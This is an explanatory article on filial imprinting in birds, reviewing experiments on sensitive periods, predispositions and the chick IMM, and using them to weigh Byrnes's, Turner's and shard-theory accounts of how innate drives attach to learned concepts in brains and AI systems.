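# Filial imprinting as an analogy for how innate drives attach to learned concepts

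## What is filial imprinting, and why do AI safety writers discuss it?

Filial imprinting is rapid early learning in which a young animal comes to recognise a particular object, usually its parent, and to prefer staying near it. It is clearest in birds that can walk soon after hatching, such as geese, ducks and domestic chickens. A gosling that hatches in an incubator and meets a person before it meets a goose will follow the person. Young birds have also followed boats, balls and boxes. Once attached, the bird calls shrilly when the object disappears, settles when it returns, and avoids strange objects.

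Imprinting is puzzling because a goose genome cannot contain a picture of one particular mother, and a gosling has no concept of her until it has seen her, yet it soon wants to be near her. Something fixed in advance has attached to something learned later. AI safety writers call the learned part the world-model, meaning the concepts and expectations that a brain or AI system builds from experience. They call the fixed part the reward function, a rule that scores what happens to a learner and so shapes what it comes to want. In animals, innate drives such as hunger play this role. A rule that exists before any learning can respond only to what the animal can detect without learning. It therefore needs a proxy detector, a crude innate circuit that responds to simple sensory signs of the target, such as a large moving shape instead of "mother".

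Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. They can specify a reward function, but the system forms its own concepts during training, including the ones they want it to care about, such as the welfare of the people it serves. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI built on brain-like principles, has proposed a circuit that would solve the gosling's version of the problem. Jacob Cannell has also drawn on imprinting, as have Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory, an account of how values grow out of reward. Turner has argued that genes cannot locate learned concepts. Much of this discussion relies on a simplified picture of what the birds do.

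### Lorenz's claims and their fate

*Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (Behroozi, Lorenzi et al., 2024) credits the original description of imprinting to Douglas Spalding, whose essay *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* dates from 1873. Oskar Heinroth, a German zoologist, later found that hand-reared ravens and owls would not breed because they courted their keepers instead of each other. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, named the phenomenon and made it famous with a long 1935 paper in German that drew heavily on geese and ducks.

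Lorenz's *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937), an English summary of that paper, distinguishes imprinting from ordinary associative learning. Imprinting is totally irreversible and happens in a brief, definite period, which lasts only a few hours in partridge chicks. The bird learns its species rather than an individual, and this early learning can determine what it will try to mate with more than a year later.

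The evidence came largely from single birds. Lorenz kept one greylag gosling away from other geese for over a week, until it reliably followed people, and then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling used the hen for warmth and followed her when no person was in sight, but two weeks later it left her and waited at the front door for a human to come out. In another case, greylag geese hatched a clutch of Muscovy duck eggs. The ducklings lived with other Muscovy ducks from their seventh week, but at about ten months the only drake among them pursued geese.

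Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, reviewed these claims against 25 years of experiments. The experiments contradict the strong claim that imprinting is irreversible. Chicks that lived with a coloured ball for three days preferred that ball, but after three days with a ball of another colour, they preferred the new one. Chicks also switched their preference from one live hen to another after three days with the second. A weaker claim, that the bird does not forget the first object, still holds. In one experiment, chicks that had switched returned to their original preference after three days alone. In another, the original preference returned when the chicks lived with both objects at once, provided that the objects differed in shape and pattern as well as colour.

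The results with live hens also suggest that chicks learn to recognize more than their species, since a chick that picks one hen over another has learned something about an individual. Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, argues that the main purpose of filial imprinting is individual recognition. Parents often attack young that are not their own, so a chick needs to know which adult is safe.

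Early experience does shape the choice of mate, but probably through a process partly separate from filial imprinting. Jean-Marie Vidal exposed young cockerels to an artificial object for 15 days, starting on day 1, day 16 or day 31 after hatching, and tested their sexual preferences at five months. The two groups exposed earliest had formed a strong filial attachment to the object but showed no sexual preference for it. The group exposed last had formed no significant filial attachment but strongly preferred the object sexually.

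The finding that chicks imprint without food, warmth or any other conventional reward has also held up well. The sight of the object seems to be reward enough. Bateson and a colleague found that chicks and ducklings straight from a dark incubator quickly learn to press a pedal that turns on a flashing, rotating light. The birds work to see a suitable object before they have learned anything about it, as we would expect if an innate drive comes first and the learned target later.

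### Measuring a preference

Following alone does not show that a bird has imprinted, because a naive chick will approach almost anything conspicuous. Researchers look instead for a preference. In the standard procedure, chicks hatch in the dark and at about a day old spend a training session with a single object. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes experiments with a rotating red box and a rotating blue cylinder, both lit from inside. Some chicks train on the box and some on the cylinder, and later each chick chooses between the two. The preference score is the percentage of the chick's approach activity that it directs at the familiar object:

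preference score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object) ÷ (total approach to both objects)

A score of 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object, and 0 means it approached only the novel one. A score of 50 means no preference, and a chick that approaches neither object also gets 50. The two objects have to be about equally attractive before training, and experimenters check this by training some chicks on each one. If every chick were trained on the red box, an inborn liking for red could be mistaken for learning. According to Bolhuis, several early claims about imprinting to sounds are inconclusive for this reason.

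With these two objects, 15 minutes of training gives a preference that lasts at least two days, and an hour gives much the same average score. In another experiment, researchers trained chicks for either 15 or 60 minutes and the next day showed half of each group the object that was new to them. Chicks that saw nothing new kept their preference. Seeing the new object weakened the preference for the original, but less so after the longer training. Two chicks with the same score can therefore differ in how easily their preference changes.

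### How long is the sensitive period?

The sensitive period is the stretch of early life when imprinting happens readily. Older texts and Byrnes call it the "critical period". Byrnes writes that in geese it falls 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and that the learning stops permanently when the period ends.

That figure probably comes from research on ducks. In *A Laboratory Approach to the Study of Imprinting* (1954), Ramsay and Hess trained 92 mallard ducklings of different ages on a papier-mâché drake that waddled, gave off heat and called "gock" through a loudspeaker. Each duckling then faced four tests in which it could go to the drake or to a female decoy. In the hardest test, the female called and moved away while the drake stayed silent. Of the 21 ducklings trained at 13 to 16 hours old, about half chose the drake in all four tests. Only three other ducklings in the experiment did so,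 and those trained after 28 hours ordinarily did not imprint.

But those figures count only perfect scores. Among ducklings that trained for ten minutes, those trained in their first four hours passed an average of 2.4 of the four tests, compared with 3.3 for those trained at 13 to 16 hours and 1.5 for those trained at 21 to 24 hours. The famous figure is the age at which imprinting was strongest under one set of conditions, not the only age at which ducklings could imprint.

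Later accounts differ on the range and the birds it applies to. *Monitor on Psychology* (2011) gave 13 to 16 hours as the prime time for Hess's ducklings to imprint. Benes, in *Konrad Lorenz, 1903–1989*, cites Hess for a range of 12 to 17 hours in "ducks, geese, and other species of birds". Popular accounts now apply the narrower range to Lorenz's goslings.

*Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes a sensitive period for imprinting that typically lasts several days but varies a great deal. Drugs can shift this period, and thyroid hormones are critical to it, but McCabe's 2026 review adds that extra thyroid hormone cannot prolong it in domestic chicks beyond about ten days after hatching. In an older experiment, a stimulus that combined sight and sound also got chicks to start following at up to ten days old.

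The sensitive period ends mostly because of imprinting itself. Bateson argues that internal maturation helps to start the period, but the bird then becomes familiar with whatever is around it, even the walls of its cage, and begins to avoid anything that looks different. It can't learn a new object if it runs away from it. He therefore rejects the image of a window that opens and shuts. The mallard data fit this account: fear of the decoy first appeared at about 24 hours, and among ducklings trained at 21 to 24 hours, only those that showed no alarm imprinted to any real extent. Ducklings reared in diffuse light, with no patterns to become familiar with, stayed responsive for longer. Enforced contact can also reduce the fear, and the bird then forms a new attachment. The ability to learn therefore seems to outlast the period in which the bird readily shows it, which is hard to reconcile with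 any model in which a timer simply switches the learning off.

Imprinting may happen at a different age in the nest than in the laboratory. Bateson points out that chicks and ducklings spend most of their first day underneath their mother and hardly seem to pay her any attention until the second.

### Predispositions

Young birds have predispositions, which are preferences for certain features that they show before they have seen those features. Some predispositions concern very simple properties, such as size and color. In one early study, ducklings approached objects larger than a matchbox and pecked at smaller ones. Chicks and ducklings also approach red and blue more readily than yellow and green. These simple predispositions are close to what AI safety writers mean by a proxy detector.

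Other predispositions involve whole clusters of features. Bolhuis describes experiments that tested whether chicks preferred a stuffed jungle fowl (a hen of the wild ancestor of domestic chickens) or a red box. Chicks reared in the dark spent two separate hours in a running wheel, still in darkness, at about a day old. They had no preference two hours later, but a day later they preferred the fowl, although they had never seen a bird. Chicks left undisturbed in the dark did not develop this preference. Other mild interventions, such as handling or exposure to light, also trigger the preference. In the running-wheel experiments, it developed only if the treatment took place roughly 20 to 40 hours after hatching.

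When the experimenters then took the stuffed fowl apart, chicks accepted a model with its wings, head and legs in the wrong places, and found a head and neck alone as attractive as the entire bird. Later work narrowed the attractive feature to the natural arrangement of eyes and mouth. However, the detector is loose enough that chicks approached a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, as readily as a stuffed hen. McCabe suggests in the 2019 review that this looseness does little harm where a lost chick has more adult fowl than predators around it.

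Naive chicks are also attracted to lifelike motion. They prefer points of light that move like the joints of a walking hen to the same points shown upside down, and they favour objects that start moving by themselves or change speed without a push. It is still uncertain how far these preferences lead to attachment, since a chick might also approach a moving object to eat it.

A predisposition can compete with training. Behroozi and colleagues kept chicks with a flickering red or blue ball, then tested which colour they chose. The two groups together preferred red, and the colour of the training ball made no significant difference. When chicks imprinted on blue saw red in a brain scanner, regions that help form imprinting memories became active. The researchers infer that these chicks had begun to imprint a second time. That is plausible, but there were only eight such chicks, and activity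 in a region does not by itself show that anything was learned there.

An innate preference can still depend on experience. Gilbert Gottlieb, an American psychologist, showed that newly hatched mallard ducklings prefer the maternal call of their own species to that of other species without having heard either. When he isolated embryos in the egg and temporarily silenced them, so that they heard neither their siblings nor themselves, their preference was less specific. To keep the normal preference after hatching, a duckling had to hear the embryonic "contact-contentment" call at its natural rate of about four notes a second, within a certain period before hatching. The preference therefore appears to depend on both genes and sounds that embryos normally hear in the egg.

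### Two processes

The evidence favours the view that the innate preference and learning operate side by side, rather than the preference acting as a filter that lets only hen-like things into memory. In one experiment, some chicks trained on the red box, some on the stuffed fowl, and some saw only white light. Over the following day, all three groups shifted towards the fowl, but the differences that training had produced stayed the same size. In another experiment, researchers let the preference for the fowl develop before training the chicks on the red box, and the chicks still learned the box well.

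The two-process theory of filial imprinting holds that one system directs a chick's attention and approach towards things with a head and neck, without needing experience of the particular object, while a separate system learns the characteristics of whatever the chick spends time with. In a farmyard, the first system leads the chick to a hen and the second attaches it to that particular hen. Brain damage can partly separate the two. Lesions of the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), the part of the chick forebrain that stores the memory of the imprinted object, abolish a preference for a box but only partly remove a preference for a stuffed fowl. The theory also explains why some attachments resist reversal. When a chick meets a fowl first and a box second, both systems draw it towards the fowl.

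Chicks can imprint on a box with no head, so learning cannot depend on the head-and-neck detector. If chicks need an innate signal to start learning about an object, that signal must come from something cruder, such as size, brightness or motion.

### More than a snapshot

During imprinting, a chick acquires more than a single fixed impression, and it helps to gather what it learns. In a 1974 experiment, Bateson and a colleague exposed day-old chicks to a red or a yellow flashing light and then let them change its colour by pressing a pedal. After 15 minutes of exposure the chicks worked to see the unfamiliar colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. Bateson explains this by proposing that attraction to the familiar and attraction to the slightly new both grow during exposure, but at different rates, so that the attraction to the new is stronger for a while. With a real hen,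 the slightly new thing would usually be another view of the same hen, so a chick that looks for it learns what she looks like from different angles.

The chick must then treat these views as one animal, and it appears to rely heavily on timing to do so. Chicks that had seen two objects in quick alternation were later slower to learn that only one of them led to food than chicks that had seen the same objects in blocks half an hour apart. Faster alternation between two views of a model hen also made the views harder to tell apart afterwards. Chicks therefore seem to group views that follow each other closely, as they do when a hen turns round, into one category.

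That category can also expand. In an experiment that Bolhuis reports, chicks lived with a string of four table-tennis balls, and every four days the experimenters swapped one ball for one of a different colour. After all four had changed, the chicks showed no significant preference between the old colour and the new. Chicks that had the whole string changed at once still preferred the original on average. The first group also had more time with the new colour, which confounds the comparison, but the result suggests how a young bird might keep recognising its siblings as they grow and their plumage changes.

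Ducklings can even attach to a relation between an object's parts. In a 2016 experiment described in McCabe's review, Martinho and Kacelnik gave ducklings about half an hour with a moving two-part object. The parts matched in shape or colour for some ducklings and differed for others. The ducklings then chose between two new objects, one with matching parts and one without. They tended to follow the object with the relation they had trained on, although nothing else about it was familiar.

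## How could a genome tie a drive to a parent the chick has yet to see?

For a chick to want to be near its own hen, some innate circuit has to respond to a memory that formed after hatching. This is the grounding problem of how to connect a fixed circuit to the right concept in a world-model that did not exist when the genome specified the circuit.

Byrnes sets out the problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of an online series on the safety of brain-like AI that he began in 2022. In his example, an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. His understanding of the remark is a pattern of firing neurons, and that pattern has to trigger an innate reaction. But he learned everything in the pattern during his life, from who Rita is to how people hint at things. Hunger is easier to explain because undernourishment is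 a state of the body, which a circuit can detect without any learned concepts. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing a feeling of hunger, making food more rewarding and slowing growth.

Which neurons come to represent Rita, or a gosling's mother, depends on the individual's experience, so the genome can't wire those neurons to the reaction in advance. Saying that the brain learns the link isn't enough either, because a learning algorithm improves by comparing its output with some standard, which something has to supply. If the standard for the gosling is "this is your mother", whatever supplies it must already be able to recognise her.

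All this assumes that the brain learns its concepts from scratch, which is disputed. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, among those who accept this claim for the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject it, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If they are right, some concepts may have a fixed location in the brain. But a chick with an inborn concept of "mother" would still have to learn which hen is its own.

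### Byrnes's circuit

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with random connections and builds the world-model. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the circuits that the genome specifies, including those for innate drives and some simple processing of sights and sounds.

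Assessors link the two. An assessor is a learned predictor that reads the world-model and reports one quantity on a wire fixed by the genome. To explain imprinting, Byrnes proposes an assessor for a quantity he labels MOMMY. It works like this:

1. The optic tectum, a visual area in the bird's midbrain, contains a proxy detector that fires when something roughly mother-like comes into view. Boots and boxes can set it off, so it can't be very discerning.
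2. When the detector fires, it sends a signal to the assessor. The assessor adjusts its connections so that whatever the bird is seeing at that moment will get a high MOMMY score in future. This is supervised learning, or learning from examples that come with the correct answer, and the detector supplies the answer.
3. When the sensitive period ends, the corrections stop for good. The assessor keeps whatever settings it has.
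4. The assessor's output travels along its fixed wire to the Steering Subsystem. Innate circuits there reward the bird for looking at the object and being near it, and also for planning to get near it.

The genome specifies where the assessor goes and where the wire leads, and the bird's experience determines what the assessor responds to, so the genome never has to locate the concept of the mother. The assessor can also learn to make finer distinctions than the detector that trained it, because it can draw on the whole world-model. For example, a detector that registers only a large moving shape can train an assessor that recognises one hen's face.

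Byrnes later suggested a variant, in a discussion with Cannell, in which the detector and the assessor both send signals to the innate circuits. The detector's influence fades as the animal ages, and the assessor's grows. This would explain how a chick can approach things before it has learned anything about them. Byrnes also gave a reason to expect the detector and the assessor to be in different parts of the brain. A fixed detector needs inputs that carry the same information in every animal, whereas a learning region can handle randomly arranged inputs because it learns which ones matter.

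He presents the circuit as practice in thinking about such algorithms, not necessarily as a central example of how social instincts work. He thought it plausible but had not read the literature deeply enough to know whether it was correct, and in the comments he called his remarks about geese "casual speculation". He left the circuit unchanged when he revised the series in January 2026. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) uses a similar scheme for people, in which the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum, does simple visual detection and the amygdala does supervised learning.

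### The hen and the box

An example with invented numbers shows why a crude detector might be good enough. Suppose that a hen is in view for 60% of the sensitive period. The detector fires on 90% of those moments. It also fires on 5% of the other moments, when a swaying branch or a passing shadow sets it off. The share of its signals that are correct is then:

(0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.54 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 96%

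The detector misses the hen a tenth of the time, perhaps when she sits still. The assessor may recognise her even then, because a sitting hen has much in common with a walking one. The false alarms do little harm if they are spread over many different things, but they could do a lot if they all came from one source. A dog that appeared only briefly but set off the detector every time could score as high as the hen, even though 96% of the signals were still correct.

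If a rotating box replaces the hen and triggers the detector 70% of the time it is in view, the detector fires at the box in 42% of all moments and at something else in 2%. About 95% of its signals therefore arrive while the box is in view, so the same circuit attaches the chick to the box. The circuit is working normally, but it depends on the mother being what most often sets off the detector, and in the experiment she is absent.

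### What the chick's brain does

If any part of the chick's brain works like Byrnes's assessor, the most obvious candidate is the IMM. It takes up about 3% of the volume of the telencephalon, the largest part of the forebrain (Solomonia and McCabe, 2015, *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting*). Researchers discovered its role by measuring how much new RNA different brain regions made during imprinting. In the IMM, the amount depended on how much the chick had learned.

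Removing the IMM on both sides before training prevents imprinting. No one has detected other effects of the operation on behaviour, and chicks without an IMM can still learn to tell two objects apart in other tasks. They therefore seem to lose something more specific than sight or the general ability to learn.

In the 2026 review, McCabe describes an experiment that created a preference artificially. The experimenters implanted electrodes in the IMM and stimulated it for a total of five hours, with bursts of pulses at either 1.5 or 4.5 a second. They then put each chick in the middle of a two-metre track with a light at each end, one flashing at each rate. The chicks approached the light that flashed at the rate of their own stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain instead did not have this effect.

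The memory is later stored outside the IMM as well. In a series of experiments, researchers destroyed the IMM on one side shortly after training and on the other side about a day later. Chicks that lost the left side first still preferred the training object after the second operation, although they had no IMM left, whereas chicks that lost the right side first no longer recognised it. So the right IMM, if it is intact after training, somehow enables a second store, called S′, to form elsewhere. *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* (Tiunova, Komissarova and Anokhin, 2019) reports that S′ starts to work four to six hours after training and can support recognition without the IMM by 26 hours.

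Nobody has established where S′ is. Tiunova and colleagues trained chicks on a rotating box, showed it to them again either one hour or 24 hours later, and measured the expression of *c-fos*, a gene that becomes active when neurons do, in six brain regions. Only the 24-hour reminder raised expression in three regions, including the IMM, while both reminders raised it in two others, including the medial striatum. But earlier researchers had found that damage to the medial striatum did not affect approach in an imprinting test, so activity in a region does not reliably indicate whether the memory depends on that region. Behroozi and colleagues suggest that S′ could be a whole network.

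The two stores also have different functions. When researchers destroyed a chick's right IMM soon after training, the chick still remembered the object but did not group objects it had seen in quick alternation. That grouping appears to depend on S′. A chick may therefore need both stores to recognise its mother from every side, an arrangement more complicated than a single assessor with a single output.

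Sleep also affects imprinting. In one experiment, chicks watched a rotating red box for two one-hour periods. One group then rested in the dark from five to 11 hours after the start of training. The other group spent those hours in a wheel that turned for one minute in every half hour, which prevented sustained sleep. The groups then swapped for another six hours. The chicks that rested first had a mean preference score of 84.8, while those disturbed first scored 56.2, which is not significantly different from no preference. Both groups had the same training and the same amount of rest, so the difference came from when they rested.

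The researchers also recorded from neurons in the IMM. By the end, the number of these neurons that responded to the box had roughly doubled in the chicks that rested first. In the other chicks, it had fallen back to about its level after the first training session. In a later experiment, weak electrical stimulation of the brain during the disturbed period prevented the loss of preference. Byrnes's circuit has no stage after training when the chick can still lose what it learned. He could add one without changing the basic idea, since the circuit describes what the assessor learns and not how neurons store it.

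### The biologists' own models

In the 2019 review, McCabe describes two models of imprinting that work without a separate teaching signal. The one by Bateson and Gabriel Horn, the neuroscientist who led much of the work on the IMM, has three layers. Analysis modules respond to features such as size, shape and colour. They connect to recognition modules, which connect to an executive module that controls approach and withdrawal.

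A connection gets stronger when the modules at both ends are active together and weaker when only the receiving module is active. Before training, the recognition modules fluctuate randomly in activity, so one happens to be highly active when the chick first sees, say, a red box. That module captures the input and suppresses the others. Further exposure strengthens the path from the box's features to the approach response.

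As in real chicks, imprinting ends the model's sensitive period, and the model can update its record of an object that changes gradually. Bateson and Horn assumed that connections strengthen four times as readily as they weaken. Researchers estimated this ratio by training chicks on one object, then training some of them on another, and measuring how far their preferences shifted. They got 4.3 to 1, but the calculation assumes that the model is right about how the brain works.

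The model also contains direct connections from the analysis modules to the executive module, which let it reproduce predispositions. These connections could partly substitute for Byrnes's detector. If movement makes a chick approach without any learning, the executive module is active while a recognition module responds to the moving object, and the connection between them gets stronger. The innate response would then guide the learning without anything comparing the chick's guess with a correct answer.

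O'Reilly built the second model with Mark Johnson, who also worked on predispositions in chicks. It represents a visual area of the forebrain and two layers of the IMM. As in the first model, connections strengthen between units that are active together, but here the units stay active for a while after their input changes. The activity from successive views of an object therefore overlaps, and the network learns to treat the views as the same thing. The model explains how a chick could learn to recognise a hen wherever she appears in its field of view, but not why the chick wants to be near her, which is the question that interests Byrnes.

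The recordings from the IMM are also hard to reconcile with these models. The number of neurons that responded to the object rose, fell and then rose again over about a day, but the response should rise steadily if shared activity simply strengthened the connections within a group of neurons. Neurons recorded together did not become more likely to fire at the same time, either. O'Reilly and Johnson's network goes through an unstable phase early in learning, but neither model accounts for the early preference for slightly unfamiliar things.

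### How well does the circuit fit?

The chick brain has something like the assessor. The IMM is in the same place in every chick, but its contents depend on what the chick has seen. After a chick is trained on either a red box or a blue cylinder, more sites in its IMM respond to the training object than in untrained chicks, while the response to the other object does not change. Byrnes's proposal needs a region like this, whose location the genome could specify even though it could not specify the contents.

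It is less clear that the IMM's output produces reward. In the brain scans by Behroozi and colleagues, regions linked to reward and social behaviour were active when chicks that had imprinted on red saw red. But chicks like red even without imprinting on it, and these chicks' response to red did not differ significantly from that of chicks that had imprinted on blue, so the activity may reflect the colour rather than the imprinted memory.

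There is also some evidence for a mechanism that controls when learning can happen, but it does not stop learning permanently. Injecting the thyroid hormone T3 into the IMM can extend the sensitive period by several days. Imprinting also raises the level of T3 in the brain. Both T3 and a first imprinting make it easier for a chick to imprint on a second object, which is close to the opposite of what Byrnes's third step predicts.

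The teaching signal is the weakest part of the circuit. The best-studied predisposition, a preference for a head and neck, does not seem to provide one. DSP4, a poison that depletes the brain chemical noradrenaline, impairs imprinting at a dose that leaves this preference intact, so the two must rely on at least partly different mechanisms. In the two-process theory, the preference only has to bring the chick to a hen, not signal that she is the right object to imprint on.

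Both accounts predict that chicks will become attached to hens and to rotating boxes, but they differ over things that would not set off a detector. In one experiment, chicks grew up with a pattern on the walls of their pen, and experimenters then rewarded them for choosing a new pattern over the familiar one. These chicks learned the task faster than chicks that had never seen the wall pattern, so they had learned something about a pattern that did not move or look like a hen. McCabe presumes that they had imprinted on it, but the result doesn't prove it. Byrnes could say that the pattern had entered the world-model without affecting the MOMMY assessor. That reply is harder to reconcile with Bateson's point that chicks come to avoid whatever looks different from their familiar surroundings, including cage walls.

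The stimulation experiment also fits awkwardly with Byrnes's proposal. The chicks acquired a preference for a flash rate from electrical pulses in the IMM, not from anything a detector in the tectum could have picked out. But the pulses may have replaced the teaching signal as well as the sight of the light, so the experiment does not rule out such a signal.

Neither of McCabe's reviews reports an experiment in which the tectum sends a teaching signal to the IMM. Visual information reaches the IMM mainly by another route, through the thalamus and a forebrain area called the visual Wulst. This is compatible with Byrnes's circuit, in which the tectum needs to supply only the teaching signal. Behroozi and colleagues found activity in the nucleus rotundus, a relay between the tectum and the forebrain, in the chicks that may have been starting to imprint on red, and they suggest that this route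 could play a minor part early in learning. But the relay carries visual information, so its activity is not evidence of a teaching signal. Another study compared chicks that preferred a model fowl with chicks that preferred a scrambled version, and found no significant difference in *c-fos* activity in the tectum. That counts against the tectum as the source of the head-and-neck preference, but the tectum could still contain a cruder detector for size or motion.

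A direct test would be to silence the tectum but leave the route through the thalamus intact while a chick watches a rotating box. If Byrnes is right, the chick should see the box but not become attached to it. If exposure alone is enough, the chick should become attached as usual, as long as it keeps looking.

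## Does imprinting show that genes can reach learned concepts?

Byrnes's circuit is meant to show how a genome could attach an innate drive to something the animal learns later. Alex Turner has argued that genomes cannot do this directly for most of what people care about. Imprinting looks like a counterexample to this claim. If Turner is right, most human values have to form in some less direct way, such as the one proposed in shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. According to shard theory, simple innate rewards build up human values, which are learned influences on decisions, each active only in some contexts. For example, a child who has enjoyed juice acquires a "shard" that favours plans leading to more juice.

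### Turner's argument

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner asks whether a genome could specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and then makes that person afraid. He thinks not, for these reasons:

1. The concept of death is part of a person's world-model, which is probably in the cortex.
2. The cortex probably starts with random connections, so the concept forms through learning.
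3. Learning does not put the concept in the same place, or encode it in the same way, in every brain. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
4. A circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, and only then, needs a connection to whatever neurons represent death in that person.
5. The genome is fixed before any neurons represent death, so it cannot specify that connection.

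Turner calls this obstacle information inaccessibility. He compares the genome to a designer who wants an AI system to value trees. The designer could try to write a rule that counts the trees the system believes exist, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will encode "tree". By the same reasoning, Turner infers that people have no innate circuits that detect sunk costs, someone's higher status or thoughts about family. He accepts that genes influence all these things, since they help to specify the whole brain.

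The third step is the easiest to question, because concepts may form at predictable positions relative to each other. Edge detectors might form in one place, shape detectors in another, and the concept of a person at a predictable position beyond them. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth have very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual relative position of "person" would miss the concept, yet blind people still care about others. One commenter objected that a different physical layout may not affect the concept or the process that locates it. Imprinting in chicks also complicates the third step, because a genome could specify the location of the IMM but not which neurons there will respond to the hen. Something would still have to learn to read the region, as Byrnes's assessor does.

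Turner says that at least one of three things must be true:

1. The genome overcame information inaccessibility, and AI designers can overcome it too.
2. The genome overcame it in some way that designers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events and concepts in people.

He argues that the genome cannot address the "vast majority" of learned concepts. That wording allows exceptions, so a bird that attaches one drive to one learned concept would not refute him. But even one exception would interest designers, who might be able to copy how it works.

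Turner also makes an exception for anything a circuit can detect directly from sensory input. Nerve cells in the retina are in predictable places, so a genome could wire them to a detector for cute faces, and the detector could trigger reward. The proxy detector in imprinting is such a circuit, and the disagreement is about whether imprinting involves anything more.

### The exchange about imprinting

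Oliver Sourbut raised imprinting in a comment, and Sourbut's side of the discussion appears in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*. Sourbut thought the genome probably does reach about half the items on Turner's list, including power, family, status and being scammed, through rough proxies. Specifying these concepts exactly would be hard and resource-intensive, Sourbut argued, but animal research had already demonstrated "hardwired proxies pointing to runtime-learned concepts". Sourbut also noted that people have quite specific physiological responses to some items on the list.

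Turner answered that the imprinting examples all rely on things the animal can sense directly, so the genome had not reached anything inaccessible. He also asked what the proxy could be in harder cases like being cheated, which has no characteristic look or sound. The candidates he could think of, such as detecting the bodily signs of anger, seemed implausible to him. He saw no reason why the physiological responses would be more likely if the genome could locate concepts than if it could not.

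Pope took the same view of imprinting, suggesting that simple circuitry attaches positive feelings to certain clusters of visual features in the animal's early environment. Those clusters usually correspond to the parents, but the circuitry is so imprecise that a young animal can also become attached to a human.

Turner is right about what starts imprinting, since the senses can detect a large moving shape. His reply is less convincing about the result, because a chick can come to prefer one hen to another, and no genome contains a detector for that particular hen. The drive therefore ends up depending on learned information, even if the innate circuitry responded only to simple stimuli. Turner can accept this, because he allows that genes shape values indirectly and denies only that they specify a circuit that locates the concept.

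### Labelling or reward?

Sourbut then distinguished two ways in which a proxy could produce an attachment. They might be called the labelling account and the reward account.

In the labelling account, which describes how Byrnes's assessor works, the detector picks out a learned concept. The detector and the chick's concept of the hen are both active when the hen is in view. This correlation connects the concept to other innate circuits, which can then use it to guide decisions.

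In the reward account, the detector only triggers reward. The chick repeats whatever brought the reward, and it forms a concept of the hen because the concept helps it get more. This reinforcement produces the attachment, and no innate circuit receives a signal that means "my hen".

Sourbut thought that Turner and Pope were exploring the reward account, but expected the reward and labelling accounts both to be partly true. The part of the brain that proposes actions might learn mainly from reward, while the part that evaluates them might rely more on labelled concepts. The difference matters for Turner's argument because labelling is much closer to what he says a genome cannot do.

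Suppose a chick can see a rotating box but cannot move towards it, so nothing rewards it for approaching. The labelling account predicts the chick will become attached anyway, since the detector only has to fire while the chick looks at the box. The simplest reward account predicts it will not learn to approach. However, the sight of the box might itself be rewarding, and the chick could learn to expect that reward and approach the box once it was free. A better experiment would leave the detector working but block the reward signal during training. If the chick still became attached, that would be evidence against the reward account.

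The existing evidence is mixed. The pedal-pressing experiments fit the reward account, which requires some sights to be rewarding before the bird has learned anything about them. But the experiments also fit the labelling account if the detector also drives the innate circuits directly at first, as in Byrnes's later variant.

Two other findings count against the simplest reward account. Chicks without an IMM do not imprint, but they can still learn to tell objects apart in other tasks. Such tasks usually involve rewards, and if these did, imprinting must require more than a general ability to learn from reward. Electrical pulses in the IMM also made chicks prefer a flashing light, though they had not been rewarded for approaching it. The pulses themselves may have been rewarding, so this result is only suggestive.

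Neither finding shows that labelling is correct. In the two-process theory, the innate preference does not have to label or reward anything. Another commenter under Turner's essay described a similar idea about fear. Researchers used to think that people had an innate fear of spiders and snakes, but more recent work suggests that the senses are biased towards noticing shapes like theirs, which gives people more chances to learn to fear them. A genome could influence a good deal of learning just by directing attention.

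### Could the genome store examples?

Another objection is that a genome could pick out a concept without encoding where in the brain it will form. One commenter imagined a genome that encodes a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain has developed, some process searches for the neuron that responds most strongly to those pictures and connects it to a drive. More generally, a genome could specify a concept by conditions it must satisfy, such as responding to certain examples or remaining stable over time. For death, the conditions might be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. These conditions would only need to pick out the best match in each brain, not define death exactly.

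Turner agreed that this was possible in theory, but he compared it to AI safety proposals that sound plausible but usually fail when tried. Another reply was that children often have to learn that death is not a long sleep, and that people could come to fear death simply because it prevents everything else they want. The commenter conceded that the fear might come from other fears, but thought some of those were also abstract and might have an innate basis.

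Stored examples could help a chick find hens in general but not identify its own mother, because evolution cannot encode one individual's appearance in the genome within a generation or two. In the labelling account, the detector solves this by selecting examples as they occur. This works well when the target is nearby and easy to detect in early life. It is less clear what would select the right examples of death or cheating.

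### Heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory leaves too little for genes to do. Studies of twins and other relatives indicate that values are partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variation between people. For behavioural traits, heritability tends to rise as people grow up. Miller argued that it should fall if genes supplied only a basic reward system and experience shaped values from there. He also cited brain-imaging studies that found heritable differences in structure and function throughout the brain, including the cortex.

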